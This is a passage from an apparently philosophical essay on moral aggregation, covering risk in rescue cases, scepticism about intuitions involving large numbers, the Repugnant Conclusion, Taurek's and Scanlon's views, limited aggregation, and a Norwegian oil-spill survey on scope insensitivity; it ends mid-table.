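The appeal to unanimity fails if everyone knows who would die. Suppose 400 people are in the front of a sinking ship and 100 are in the back, and the certain rescue reaches only the front. The gamble lowers the chance of survival from 100 to 90 per cent for the 400 and raises it from zero to 90 per cent for the 100. The larger group therefore has good reason to object to the gamble.

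One can still add up the changes. The 400 lose 10 percentage points each and the 100 gain 90 each, for an expected net gain of 50 lives. But adding them this way requires assuming that gains to some people can offset losses to others in proportion to their size. Starting from unanimity was attractive because it did not require that assumption.

Carlsmith doubts that knowing the victims should matter. If it did, he argues, all 500 should pay to keep the rescuer from finding out who is in the back of the ship. That consequence is awkward, but once the rescuer knows, the 500 still no longer all agree, because each of the 400 is being asked to accept a 10 per cent risk of death for someone else's sake.

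The gamble may still be right. Each person in the back has far more to lose from the certain rescue than anyone in the front does from the gamble, so a view that compares people one at a time would also favour gambling. Yeo lists related reasons in *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences*, including a right to some chance of survival and the value of making people's chances more equal. But these are reasons of fairness, so they would not show that value rises in proportion to the number of lives saved.

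### The case for playing safe

Yeo uses the term "moral risk aversion" for the view that a rescuer must choose a certain benefit over a gamble with the same expected benefit, such as saving 45 people for certain over a 90 per cent chance of saving 50. Preferring to save 400 people for certain over a gamble that saves 450 on average requires a stronger aversion to risk, because the rescuer must be willing to give up an average of 50 lives for certainty.

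One argument for caution, which Yeo takes from the philosopher Lara Buchak, is that we don't know how much risk strangers would accept, so we should not impose more than they might want. Any of the 400 people in the front of the ship might refuse a 10 per cent risk of death, so the argument applies to them. But it fails when a lottery picks the survivors, because even the most cautious person prefers a 90 per cent chance of living to an 80 per cent one.

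Buchak's own decision theory also allows a rescuer to be cautious about the total, by giving a good outcome less weight than its probability. If a moderately cautious rescuer uses the square of the probability as the weight, the gamble is worth 0.81 × 500 = 405 lives, which is still more than the certain rescue. If a very cautious rescuer uses the cube, the gamble is worth about 365 lives, and the certain rescue is better.

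Few people seem to think caution is a duty in such cases. Yeo asked 400 people online about choices with equal expected numbers of survivors and analysed the 201 responses left after excluding people who failed an attention check. Moral risk aversion, the view that one must choose the certain rescue, was less popular than both the view that either option is permissible and the view that one must take the gamble. The sample is small, but the results do not support the idea that people generally have the intuition that the certain rescue is obligatory.

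The better argument for playing safe, which Yeo attributes to the decision analyst Ralph Keeney, is that a rescuer has a duty to guard against the worst outcome, here the death of all 500. The argument is most plausible when those people make up a whole village, since the survival of 400 would preserve families and a way of life. It is much less plausible for 500 strangers scattered across a continent, because dying on the same day would not make their deaths worse.

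## Does our poor grasp of large numbers discredit our intuitions about them?

Many of the best-known objections to adding up harms and benefits involve enormous numbers, such as the dust specks in the eyes of 3^^^3 people. Defenders of adding up often reply that nobody can picture so many people, so nobody's reaction should carry much weight. This view, called large-number scepticism, would extend the case against intuition from quick decisions about donations to the considered judgements of philosophers who have studied such examples for years.

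### The Repugnant Conclusion

Much of the debate is about a claim that Derek Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion in 1984. According to this claim, for any population of at least ten billion people who all have a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, other things equal, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Most philosophers find this very hard to believe, but anyone who measures welfare on a single scale and ranks populations by the total has to accept it, because enough small amounts add up to more than any fixed large one.

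Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, believes it. He compares three worlds, scoring each life by its welfare, with 0 for a life neither worth living nor worth avoiding:

| World | Who lives there | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 100 | 100 million |
| A+ | The same 1 million at 101, plus 99 million others at 1 | 200 million |
| Z | The same 100 million people as in A+, all at 3 | 300 million |

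A+ seems better than A, since everyone in A gains and the newcomers have lives worth living. Z seems better than A+, since it has more total welfare, a higher average and no inequality. If both comparisons are right, and "better than" is transitive, Z is better than A. Yet most people who compare A and Z directly prefer A. Huemer rejects the intuition that A is better, so he needs to explain why it would mislead us.

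### Why intuition might fail at scale

In *Weighing lives*, Broome (2004) compares moral thinking to building bridges. The first builders could judge a log by eye because they had handled wood all their lives. When people began to cross broad rivers with steel and concrete, they could no longer judge by eye and had to calculate. The cables of a suspension bridge still look too thin. Our moral intuitions come from dealing with a few people at a time, and Broome thinks we need a theory to judge cases involving tens of billions.

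Broome also notes that a bridge falls down if the engineer has made a mistake, but nothing visible happens when a moral theory is wrong. He concludes that moral theorists must be exceptionally careful. This difference also weakens his comparison with engineering, because engineers learned to trust calculation over the eye by seeing that bridges designed by calculation stayed up. A theory of population has no such record. Its support comes from general principles and from cases involving a few people, so applying it to billions is itself an extrapolation from small numbers.

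Huemer's more psychological explanation is that all quantities beyond a certain size feel much the same to us. Most of us would be hardly more pleased to be promised a billion years of some pleasure than a million. When we compare worlds A and Z, he argues, our feelings depend on the average welfare in each world and hardly at all on how many people live there.

Huemer also says that we underestimate how much small quantities add up to. If you could fold a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick in half fifty times, it would be about 18 million miles thick, though most people guess less than a hundred feet. Huemer thinks people make the same mistake when they say that no number of headaches could be as bad as a death. But people drop their guess about the paper once they calculate its thickness, whereas they may still prefer A after calculating that Z contains three times as much welfare,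 because the calculation doesn't show whether the total is what matters.

Huemer borrows another argument from the philosopher Alastair Norcross. If one death is worse than any amount of inconvenience, we should cut speed limits drastically, but hardly anyone wants to. Like Yudkowsky's point about driving an extra mile to save $10, this argument shows that people are inconsistent without relying on their ability to imagine anything. It is weaker than it looks, because each driver who accepts a higher limit gets the saved time as well as the extra risk.

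The psychologist Joshua Greene reaches a similar position from his account of how moral judgement works. He compares the mind to a camera. Quick emotional responses are the automatic settings, which suit familiar scenes, and slow, deliberate reasoning, which he links to weighing costs and benefits, is the manual mode for everything else. A choice between populations of billions is very unfamiliar, so on this account we should reason it out. But philosophers have reasoned about the Repugnant Conclusion for four decades, and most still reject it.

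Nick Beckstead, a philosopher associated with effective altruism, advises more generally that we distrust a judgement if a known bias would have produced it anyway. Scope insensitivity would lead people to prefer A to Z, which is a reason to be less confident in that preference. But a bias can also push people towards a correct answer.

Some defenders of the Repugnant Conclusion instead say that we reject it because we underrate the lives in Z. Nebel (2022), in *Totalism without Repugnance*, points out that this defence makes the negative version harder to accept. In that version, also discussed by Baker (2024), enough lives just short of being worth living are worse than any number of horrible ones. If comfortable Western lives are barely worth living, then enough slightly less comfortable lives could be worse than billions of lives of torture. Doubts about large numbers apply equally to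 both versions, which may be why sceptics rely on them so much.

### Errors of size

The sceptic's argument, in the form Pummer (2013), in *Intuitions about large number cases*, gives it, has two premises and a conclusion:

1. We cannot imagine very large numbers in the way that these comparisons require.
2. Our intuitions about the comparisons are reliable only if we can.
3. So those intuitions are unreliable.

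Despite our poor grasp of large numbers, we can still trust many of our beliefs about them. We can know that 7 billion mild pains are worse than 100,000 without picturing either number, because more pains are worse, other things equal. Our poor grasp becomes a problem when we compare a larger group with a smaller one whose members each have more at stake.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Our intuitive grasp of the repugnant conclusion*, attributes the problem to these trade-offs rather than to large numbers as such. Figueredo (2021), in *Porque devemos desconfiar da intuição repugnante*, illustrates Gustafsson's idea with 10 billion people at welfare 99 and a trillion at welfare 1. The larger population has the higher total welfare, 1,000 billion against 990 billion. But if we imagine it as only 2 per cent smaller than it is, its total drops to 980 billion and the smaller population seems better.

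The example depends on the totals being close. With 100 trillion people at welfare 1, we would have to underestimate their number by more than 99 per cent to get the ranking wrong. Those who reject the Repugnant Conclusion believe that no number would be enough, and a fixed margin of error cannot explain that. In the bachelor's thesis *The Repugnant Conclusion and intuitions about large number cases*, Jacobsson (2019) argues that Gustafsson also needs to explain why people's judgements are so systematic. Random errors would make people overestimate Z about as often as they underestimate it.

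A steady compression of large numbers does not explain the belief either. Suppose people's sense of a population grows as N^b with b at 0.25, near the top of the range for the payments compared earlier, while they judge welfare accurately. Z has a hundred times as many people as A but feels only about three times as large, so A seems much better. But Z would seem better once it had more than about 1.2 trillion people. To predict that no number of people would make Z seem better, the sceptic needs Huemer's stronger claim that beyond some point additional people make practically no impression.

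Jacobsson also suggests that Broome will have difficulty with versions of the case that use small numbers. Five people at welfare 100 have a smaller total than 600 people at welfare 1, and most of us have some feel for 600 people, but many would still prefer the group of five. A sceptic could answer that an excellent life is worth thousands of barely good ones rather than a hundred, in which case a fair test would need larger numbers.

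### What the evidence on scope supports

In *Against Large Number Scepticism* (2022), the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen replies to Broome and Huemer, and to more empirical arguments by Greene and Adam Cureton. He considers four kinds of evidence: contingent valuation surveys, people's diminishing sensitivity to additional deaths, the limits of the brain's basic number systems, and people's stronger response to single victims. He concludes that none of it makes a convincing case for scepticism.

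There are good reasons to agree. In the bird survey, each person saw one number and named a price, whereas someone who rejects the Repugnant Conclusion compares two populations directly. Diminishing sensitivity is consistent with preferring A to Z, but as the calculation above shows, it does not by itself predict that people would prefer A however large Z became.

The other two kinds of evidence may also discredit our intuitions about small numbers. Psychologists generally think the brain has one system that tracks up to about three or four objects exactly and another that estimates larger quantities roughly. If those limits made moral judgement unreliable, we could not trust our judgements about even a dozen people. We overcome the limits by counting and using numerals, which work as well for billions as for dozens. Similarly, if one victim moves donors more than two or eight do, the distortion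 starts well within the range that Broome thinks our intuitions are suited to. Someone who distrusts only our intuitions about large numbers needs evidence of an additional problem that arises when numbers become large.

### Hangnails and torture

Pummer grants that we cannot imagine very large numbers but argues that intuition can still give us a reason to reject claims about them. His example, Hangnails for Torture, is the claim that for any session of excruciating torture that one person suffers for at least two years, there is some number of very mildly annoying hangnail pains, each lasting a minute and felt by a different person, that would be worse. Many people find this plainly false. Pummer argues that we have a reason to reject it now if we are justified in believing that versions of ourselves who could imagine any number of hangnail pains would still find it false.

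To work out what someone who could grasp large numbers would think, Pummer starts with quantities we can imagine. A year contains about 525,000 minutes, so a year of hangnail pain amounts to about 525,000 one-minute pains. He asks whether two years of the worst torture we can imagine is worse than 4 years of hangnail pain, then 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128. We can picture 128 years of it as 128 people who each have a hangnail for a year. Spreading the same minutes over millions of people, one minute each, would surely not make the pain worse overall.

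Suppose that, with unlimited imagination, we would judge the hangnails worse than the torture beyond some number of years. Pummer argues that we should then become less confident that the torture is worse as the number of years approaches that point. But he and many others are as sure at 128 years as at 8. He concludes that there is no such point, and that we would still reject Hangnails for Torture with unlimited imagination.

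Some people say they do lose a little confidence as the numbers grow. Pummer suspects they are noticing that more hangnail pain is always worse than less, which can be true even if the total never becomes as bad as torture. He doubts that many people become less sure, as a crowd grows, that preventing the torture and murder of a child is better than giving everyone in the crowd one lick of a lollipop. His argument is only meant to show that people who share his reactions have a reason to trust them, and he makes no claim about those whose confidence really does fall.

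Pummer also considers an extrapolation in the other direction. Perhaps 10,000 hangnail pains, about a week's worth, are worse than one second of torture. Then 20,000 seem worse than two seconds, 30,000 worse than three, and so on. If we stayed equally confident as both quantities grew, we should conclude that enough hangnail pains would be worse than two years of torture. Pummer replies that once the torture lasts for minutes, hours or days, many people find it doubtful or implausible that any number of hangnail pains could be worse.

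Figueredo rejects Pummer's method altogether because it relies on what we would think if we had powers of imagination that no human has. Following the philosopher Peter van Inwagen, Figueredo doubts that we can know whether beings with such an imagination are possible. The doubt is reasonable, but it applies equally to sceptics who suggest that we would accept Hangnails for Torture if we could picture the numbers.

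### Does extrapolating from small numbers beg the question?

The exchange rate in the reverse argument shows roughly how far Pummer has to extrapolate. Two years contain about 63 million seconds. At 10,000 hangnail pains per second of torture, matching the torture would take 630 billion hangnail pains, or 1.2 million years of hangnail pain. The sequence from 4 to 128 years reaches only about a ten-thousandth of that total. Pummer thinks we can arguably imagine tens of thousands of people, as football fans do when they picture a full stadium, but even 50,000 people with a year of hangnail pain each would make up only 4 per cent of it.

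Someone dropping grains of sand onto one side of a huge pair of scales, with a car on the other, would be just as certain that the car was heavier after 128 grains as after 4, yet enough sand would outweigh it. We should expect steady confidence over a short range whether the balance tips far beyond that range or never tips. Pummer's sequence is therefore evidence against a tipping point at a few hundred years, but hardly any evidence against one at a million years.

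This does not make his argument circular, because he does not assume that hangnail pains could never outweigh torture. But treating 128 years as a guide to a million requires us to think that the hangnails get no closer to being as bad as torture, rather than getting closer very slowly, and the two sides disagree about that. The comparison with sand cannot settle it for the sceptic either, because critics of Hangnails for Torture deny that badness adds up the way weight does.

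His answer to the reverse argument is stronger. At 10,000 hangnail pains per second of torture, an hour of torture corresponds to 36 million hangnail pains, or about 68 years of them. That is well within the range he tested, so if people hesitate there, the sceptic cannot easily attribute it to numbers too large to imagine. But they may hesitate only because an hour of continuous torture is far more than 3,600 times as bad as a second of it. If so, the exchange rate has to rise with the length of the torture, but some number of hangnails could still be enough.

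Huemer draws the opposite lesson from a similar test. Some philosophers hold that fifty years of ecstasy is better than any amount of mild pleasure. But a single second of ecstasy seems worse than a thousand years of mild pleasure. Huemer infers that fifty years of ecstasy seemed unbeatable only because we can't grasp how long the mild pleasure would have to last to be better. Pummer's own example raises a similar problem for his view. If a week of hangnail pain can be worse than a second of torture, the intensity of torture isn't enough to make it worse than any amount of hangnail pain. Its duration must matter too, and any exact duration at which torture becomes worse than any amount of hangnail pain will look arbitrary.

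### Differences in kind

Someone may refuse to trade torture for hangnails without trying to picture how many people would have hangnails. Vinding (2022), in *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality*, defends the view that no amount of mild discomfort can be worse than one instance of extreme suffering. He compares it with the view that ugly art is bad but that no quantity of it could be as bad as extreme suffering. A person who holds this second view thinks that ugly art and extreme suffering are bad in different ways, and that adding more ugly art never turns one kind of badness into the other, so they need not have underestimated how much ugly art there might be.

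Vinding also points out that studies of scope insensitivity compare different amounts of the same kind of thing, and do not test trade-offs between very different afflictions. He thinks we also fail to imagine intensity, since people who are comfortable cannot grasp how bad torture is. Some survivors say that nobody who has been spared it can comprehend it. A sceptic who corrects for our neglect of numbers should also correct for this neglect of intensity, and nobody has shown which correction is larger.

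The view can be precise about numbers. Nebel scores each life as (i, t), where i measures important goods, which might include friendship and knowledge, and t measures trivial goods such as mild pleasures. The population with the higher total i is better, and total t matters only when those totals are equal. A million lives at (1, 0) add up to (1,000,000, 0), and a trillion lives at (0, 1) add up to (0, 1,000,000,000,000). The first population is therefore better, and would still be better however many (0, 1) lives we added to the second.

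This calculation includes every life and still avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, because it drops the usual assumption that enough of any small good must exceed any large one. Mathematicians call this assumption the Archimedean property. It holds for the real numbers, but whether it holds for welfare is a question about value, which more careful multiplication cannot answer. Nebel himself considers the calculation's simple ordering too extreme, since the slightest gain in important goods would outweigh any loss of trivial ones, and he develops a milder version.

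Even Vinding's view gives numbers great weight in practice. Suppose one in a million people who seem mildly uncomfortable is actually in agony. Ten million such people would then include ten in agony on average, and helping them could matter more than helping one person visibly in agony. Vinding accepts this and thinks scope neglect may well mislead us in real decisions like this. He adds that our sense of such risks may also distort our reactions to thought experiments in which every pain is mild by stipulation.

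### Does calling it an error assume the answer?

To call a response a bias is to say that it ignores something it should take into account, or takes into account something it should ignore. The philosopher Selim Berker made this point in 2009 against Greene and Peter Singer. Most people think it wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that will otherwise kill five. Greene traced such judgements to a special reluctance to cause harm "up close and personal", and Singer took this as a reason to discount them. Lenman (2015) reports in *Scepticism about Intuition* that Berker replied that the finding discredits the judgement only if closeness is morally irrelevant, and that the belief in its irrelevance is itself an intuition, not an experimental result.

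Lenman also gives a case in which debunking clearly works. Psychologists have hypnotized people to feel disgust at the word "often". If you disapproved of a man on hearing that he often gives to charity, and then learned that you had been hypnotized, you would withdraw the judgement, because everyone agrees that the word has no bearing on his character. The case against flat payments for birds is almost as simple, at least if we read the payments as judgements of value, since few people deny that more deaths are worse. But people do not similarly agree that a large enough number of barely good lives must be better than a million excellent ones.

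Singer answers that some intuitions deserve more trust than others. He thinks the judgement that five deaths are worse than one is closer to a self-evident axiom than to a gut reaction, and that evolution gave us no special reason to hold it. Lenman objects that a general concern for other people could have evolved too, for instance because it improved a person's reputation, and that an evolutionary explanation doesn't discredit a value by itself. Moral philosophers who rely on intuition also already rank intuitions by how well they stand up to scrutiny.

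Huemer's answer is better because it does not assume that numbers matter in the disputed way. He argues that our intuitions would be largely insensitive to the size of Z's population whether or not size is morally relevant. We don't need to know the temperature to distrust a thermometer that always reads 20 degrees. Likewise, if we would prefer A either way, that preference is not evidence that size is irrelevant.

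That answer works against people who compare A and Z by imagining what each world would be like. It has much less force against those who prefer A because they think friendship and knowledge differ in kind from mild pleasure, since they would give the same reason if both worlds were small enough to picture. Even when the answer works, it only removes the intuition as evidence for A and gives no reason to think Z is better.

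Huemer accepts that an explanation of the error is not decisive. It is one of five considerations he thinks count towards revising an intuition. The others are that the intuition conflicts with firm and widely shared intuitions, that several independent arguments oppose it, that it lacks support from other intuitions or from a good theory, and that the contrary view has a natural explanation. Most of the case for preferring Z therefore has to come from arguments such as the one about A+. Broome (2025) argues in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy* that some arguments with many small steps are invalid, including Parfit's for the Repugnant Conclusion. But Huemer's argument has only two steps, so those who prefer A have to reject one of them or deny that "better than" is transitive.

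## Can it be right not to add up many small harms?

Someone who would spare one person torture rather than spare any number of people a dust speck may have no difficulty understanding large numbers. On several moral theories, small harms to different people do not add up to a large one, whether there are fifty people or fifty trillion. The philosopher John Taurek went further and held that numbers do not matter even when every harm is a death.

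### Taurek's coin

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, imagines owning a life-saving drug that six strangers need. One of them needs all of it to survive, and the other five need only a fifth each. Most people think the five should get it. Taurek would toss a coin to give each person an even chance, and he would do the same if the choice were between one person and fifty.

Taurek first argues that if David owned the drug, he could keep it without wronging anyone. If someone urged him to give it up because five deaths are worse than one, he could fairly ask, "Worse for whom?" His own death is worse for him, and none of the five loses more because the other four also die. Taurek then claims that if David may save himself, anyone else may save him, so nobody has a duty to save the five.

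Taurek would save five equally valuable objects from a fire rather than a sixth, because the five are worth five times as much to him. But he cares about people because of what each of them stands to lose, and nobody stands to lose five lives. Likewise, he argues, mild headaches in a large crowd do not add up to a migraine for anyone.

In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) rejects the inference from what David may do to what everyone else may do. David may keep the drug because his own life is at stake, but a bystander's is not. Taurek's reasoning would also allow a bystander to save one stranger's arm rather than another's life, even if neither rescue required any sacrifice, because the first stranger would have been allowed to save his own arm. Taurek accepts this implication, but few others would.

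Parfit also sees nothing mysterious in a sum of suffering. Fifty headaches in one person's life involve more suffering than one, although the person never feels all fifty at once. Fifty people with one headache each suffer about as much in total, although none of them feels that total either.

The philosopher Frances Kamm argues against Taurek without adding up harms. It is worse if Beth and Carl both die than if only Beth dies, because it is worse for Carl and better for nobody. Beth's death is as bad as Anna's, so the deaths of Beth and Carl are worse than Anna's alone. Taurek can reject this argument by insisting that an outcome can be worse for someone but never simply worse. But anyone who agrees with him must be willing to toss a coin to decide whether to save one stranger or a million, and that is much harder to accept than the claim that only David has David's permission.

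### Jones and the World Cup

Many people who would save the five still refuse to add up small harms. Bertram's *Philosophers and the World Cup* (2006) quotes T. M. Scanlon's best-known example in support of refusing, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station. His hand is mashed and he is getting extremely painful shocks. To free him, we would have to interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. If we wait an hour until the match ends, his injury will get no worse, but the shocks will continue.

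Scanlon thinks we should free Jones at once, however many people are watching. On his theory, contractualism, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and people can object to a principle only on their own behalf. Jones can object to an hour of agony, while each viewer can object only to missing fifteen minutes of football.

Bertram doubted that most people share this verdict. One of his commenters added that the viewers would miss a benefit while Jones suffers a harm, so the case may not isolate the effect of the number of people. A cleaner version would give each viewer a mild headache instead.

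Perhaps Jones comes first only because he is the worst off. Parfit devised a case that separates this explanation from the refusal to add up small harms. Yesterday many people were in agony, while one man, Z, had only minor pain. Today we can spare Z a day of agony or spare each of the others a day of minor pain. Whoever we don't help will have had one day of agony and one of minor pain, so Z would be no worse off without our help than each of the others would be without it. Anyone who would still help Z, however many others there are, needs a reason besides concern for the worst off. One such reason is that Z has more at stake today than any other person, which is what matters if we compare people one at a time.

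But if we only ever compare people one at a time, it is unclear why we should save five lives rather than one. Scanlon answered that one life on each side balances out, and that a further person could reasonably reject a principle under which her presence made no difference. When the harms are unequal, he let numbers count only if the lesser harm is serious enough to be "relevant" to the greater one. Zhang's *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* (2024) quotes Scanlon's later remark that he never thought he had solved the problem. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025), Scanlon wrote that it may have been a mistake to develop a specific moral theory from the idea of justifiability to others.

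### Voorhoeve's rule

Limited aggregation is the view that harms to many may be added against one person's harm only if each is serious enough in comparison. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, turned it into a rule, which works as follows:

1. Give a claim to everyone whose well-being is at stake. The claim is stronger the more the person would gain from help and the worse off they would otherwise be.
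2. Compare each claim with the strongest claim that competes with it.
3. Discard the claim if it is too weak by comparison.
4. Add up the strengths of the remaining claims on each side, and help the side with the larger total.

In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, Voorhoeve (2015) decides whether a claim is too weak to count against a stronger one by asking whether the person who has it could permissibly put it first if the choice were theirs. Someone about to become paraplegic may use their own resources to prevent it rather than to cure a stranger's fatal illness, though saving the stranger would be admirable. But nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so the claim to be spared a headache is too weak to count against the stranger's life.

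Voorhoeve does not discuss broken legs, but his test seems to exclude them. It would be wrong to let a stranger die to avoid a few months in plaster. The table gives each claim an invented strength, with a death at 1,000, to show how the rule differs from simply adding:

| Harm | Strength | May one avoid it rather than save a stranger's life? | Number that outweighs a death if we add everything | Number on Voorhoeve's rule |
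|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraplegia | 200 | Yes | 6 | 6 |
| Broken leg that heals | 5 | Probably not | 201 | None |
| Mild headache for a day | 0.01 | No | 100,001 | None |

If the fracture left a bad enough limp, its victims' claims would pass the test, and a couple of hundred of them could outweigh a death. A small difference in severity can therefore determine whether any number of injuries could outweigh a death.

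The philosopher John Halstead objected that there are endless ways to combine adding and not adding, and that a cut-off needs more support than its agreement with our verdicts. Voorhoeve's test has some independent appeal. If we put ourselves in the place of each person with a headache, we can't sympathize with a wish to take priority over someone who is dying. But Parfit's reply to Taurek raises a doubt. If permission to favour oneself doesn't extend to bystanders, it is not obvious why it should determine which claims a bystander counts.

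### From torture to mild pain in small steps

Yudkowsky's chain from torture to dust specks follows a pattern that philosophers call a spectrum argument. Pummer credits Larry Temkin, Alastair Norcross and Stuart Rachels, writing between 1996 and 1998, with discussing the choice between torture and mild pains that his own example uses. The argument shows that four plausible claims cannot all be true:

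1. One person's torture is worse than a very mild pain for any number of people.
2. Any pain is less bad than a slightly milder one that enough additional people suffer.
3. A series of such small reductions leads from torture to very mild pain.
4. If A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C.

Suppose each step makes the pain 10% less intense and gives it to ten times as many people. After 100 steps, the pain is less than 1/30,000 as intense as the torture, and 10^100 people feel it. By claims 2 and 4, this stage is worse than the torture, which contradicts claim 1.

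Norcross, like Yudkowsky, gives up claim 1. Vinding and others who think extreme suffering differs in kind from discomfort reject claim 2. They must then hold that the series contains two very similar pains such that no amount of the milder one could be worse than a single case of the other. Claim 3 is hard to deny. Temkin and Rachels question claim 4, the transitivity of "worse than".

Scanlon, Kamm and Voorhoeve can avoid this choice because their theories are about whom to help, not which outcome is worse. In *On Limited Aggregation*, Tomlin (2017) argues that even utilitarians should not expect "ought to be chosen over" to be transitive. Suppose we must give a prize to A, B or C. Onlookers would be happiest if A won, then B, then C, but C would be miserable about losing to A in particular. A utilitarian may then have to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

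Limited aggregation produces similar cycles. Wu's *Aggregation and Reductio* uses a version on which saving 20 arms outweighs saving one life and saving 20 fingers outweighs saving one arm, but no number of fingers outweighs a life. If we can save one life, 20 arms or 400 fingers, Voorhoeve's rule excludes the fingers because they compete with a life, so we save the arms. Without the dying person, the fingers count again and we save them instead, so the presence of someone we were not going to help changes our choice between the other two groups.

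Voorhoeve replies, in effect, that saving the fingers is a morally different option when it means passing over a dying person. Tomlin finds such replies convincing. But Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, argues that Voorhoeve does not solve the problems his cycles create.

### Mixed groups

Tomlin thinks the more serious problem arises when people in the same group have different amounts at stake. Suppose one person faces death, with a claim of 95, and ten others face severe impairment, with claims of 10 each. The ten win by 100 to 95. Now add ten people facing mild impairment, with claims of 1 each, to each side, and suppose mild impairment is relevant to severe impairment but not to death. The ten added to the dying person's side compete with nothing worse than severe impairment, so their claims count. The ten added to the other side compete with a death,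 so their claims don't. The dying person's group now wins by 105 to 100, and it would still win if the other side had gained a thousand such people instead of ten.

We can avoid this result by comparing every claim with the strongest one on either side, which excludes all the mild impairments. But Horton (2018), in *Always Aggregate*, argues that a view that escapes the first problem runs into another. Wu illustrates it with three separate choices on three days:

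| | What limited aggregation tells us to save | What it tells us to give up |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 40 arms | 2 lives |
| Tuesday | 1,600 fingers | 80 arms |
| Wednesday | 1 life | 3,200 fingers |
| Total | 1 life, 40 arms, 1,600 fingers | 2 lives, 80 arms, 3,200 fingers |

If we follow limited aggregation in each day's choice, we save half as many lives, arms and fingers as we could have. Yet if we chose once between the two totals, limited aggregation would require us to take the larger one.

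Hart (2024) argues in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* that the problem of newcomers would be devastating but can be avoided, while the problem of combined choices can't be avoided but is less serious. Hart seems to underestimate the second problem. Like the donor who took the square root of each rescue separately, limited aggregation gives answers that depend on how we divide up the choices, even when we can foresee all three. If we save the two lives on Monday because of what we will face later in the week, we do better overall, but we depart from the verdict that made the view attractive.

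### Small risks to many people

*Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* (Horton, 2020) raises a related problem about risk. In a version based on Wu's simplified cases, we can cure a stranger's headache at a one-in-ten-million risk of killing somebody else. This seems acceptable, since people impose small risks on others whenever they drive to buy aspirin. In a second case, a corridor has ten million people with headaches in rooms on the left and ten million other people in rooms on the right. At each pair of rooms, we can press a button that cures the headache and gives the person opposite one ticket in a ten-million-ticket lottery. At the end, the holder of the winning ticket dies.

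Each press looks just like the single cure. But if we press every button, someone is certain to die so that ten million people can be cured of a headache, which is not allowed under limited aggregation. When the risks are independent, a death is still almost certain if enough people face them. If a hundred million people each face a separate one-in-ten-million risk, ten die on average, and the chance that nobody dies is about 1 in 22,000.

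One response is to measure each claim by the risk the person faces beforehand, which philosophers call an ex ante approach. Nobody in the corridor faces more than a one-in-ten-million chance of death, so we may press every button. But when we don't know who will die, this approach no longer implies that a death outweighs any number of headaches.

Refusing to add up small harms can also lead us to save fewer lives on average. *Summary: Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* presents a case from the philosopher Emma Curran. A donor can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten patients, or fund AI safety research in a country of 100 million people. The research would cut each person's lifetime risk of dying from AI from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 2 million, saving 50 lives on average. Each patient's claim is about two million times stronger than any other citizen's, so the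 patients come first if we compare people one at a time. They also come first under limited aggregation if we discard the tiny reductions in risk.

An ex post approach instead gives the claim to whoever actually dies. It forbids pressing all the buttons, but it also seems to forbid many ordinary activities that spread small risks over millions of people. Steuwer argues in *Limits to Aggregation and Uncertain Rescues* that this approach faces a dilemma of its own when we are uncertain what will happen. *Risks and Weak Aggregation* defends using the ex ante approach in cases without conflict between people and the ex post approach where we know there is such a conflict.

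Wu instead denies that what is right in each choice must be right for the whole series. If one more second of great pain would spare a hundred people an hour of it, you should accept the extra second, however much you have already suffered. A billion such choices would add up to almost 32 years of pain, and morality does not require that of anyone. The example shows that Horton's reasoning fails in at least some cases. But in Wu's example one person's burden grows until it is too much to ask, whereas whoever presses the buttons in the corridor gives up nothing. So the analogy alone does not explain why it would be wrong to press all the buttons if it is not wrong to press each one.

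### What these theories protect

Parfit pointed out in 1978 that one can refuse some trade-offs without accepting Taurek's view. He suggested that the urgency of a person's claim need not match the badness of the outcome. We could then think we should prevent one great harm rather than any number of much smaller ones, and still agree that it is worse if a million people suffer than if one does. If we could save either one person or a million from equal harms, we should save the million.

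Someone with this view can refuse to let one person be tortured to spare others dust specks, and so reject one premise of Yudkowsky's argument. But the view does not support valuing 2,000 lives and 200,000 lives equally. Everyone in both groups faces death, so all their claims count, and the larger group's claims add up to a hundred times as much.

Taurek's view gives little support to flat valuations of birds either. He would toss a coin when only one of two groups can be saved, but a programme that saved the same 2,000 birds and 198,000 others would leave no bird worse off. And if birds matter only because people value them, they are like the objects in his fire example, whose numbers he would count.

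## Can it be reasonable to pay or feel the same for many lives as for few?

Someone who offers the same sum to save 2,000 lives as to save 200,000 may have only so much to spare, or may doubt that the larger project will work. When people have reasons like these, their equal offers are poor evidence that they misjudge what is at stake. Each reason predicts a different pattern of answers, so we can check how much each one explains why offers stay the same.

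### The Norwegian oil-spill survey

Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, tested several of these reasons in a web survey of 1,400 Norwegians. Respondents read that a shipping accident was certain to cause an oil spill in Lofoten, a famous Arctic archipelago, within ten years unless the government took further precautions. Each respondent considered one of four spills, ranging from a small one that would soil 5 km of coast to a very large one that would soil 400 km, and voted for or against a yearly tax increase to prevent it. The proposed increase varied at random from 100 to 2,500 Norwegian kroner (NOK), so the votes show how support falls as the price rises.

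From these votes, Lopes and Kipperberg estimated that the average household would pay NOK 1,086 a year to prevent the small spill, 1,418 for the medium one, 1,639 for the large one and 1,869 for the very large one. Only the difference between the smallest and the largest was statistically significant. They had first dropped about a quarter of the respondents, mainly people who gave only protests or other invalid reasons for their vote. Keeping them weakens the response to spill size.

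Eighty times as much oiled coast therefore raised payments by 72 per cent. The average household would pay about NOK 217 per kilometre for the first 5 km and NOK 2 per kilometre for the other 395. The table shows how the estimates change under different assumptions (in NOK per household per year):

| Estimate | Small spill | Very large spill | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1,086 | 1,869 | 1.7 |
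| Allowing for low household income | 1,248 | 1,967 | 1.6 |
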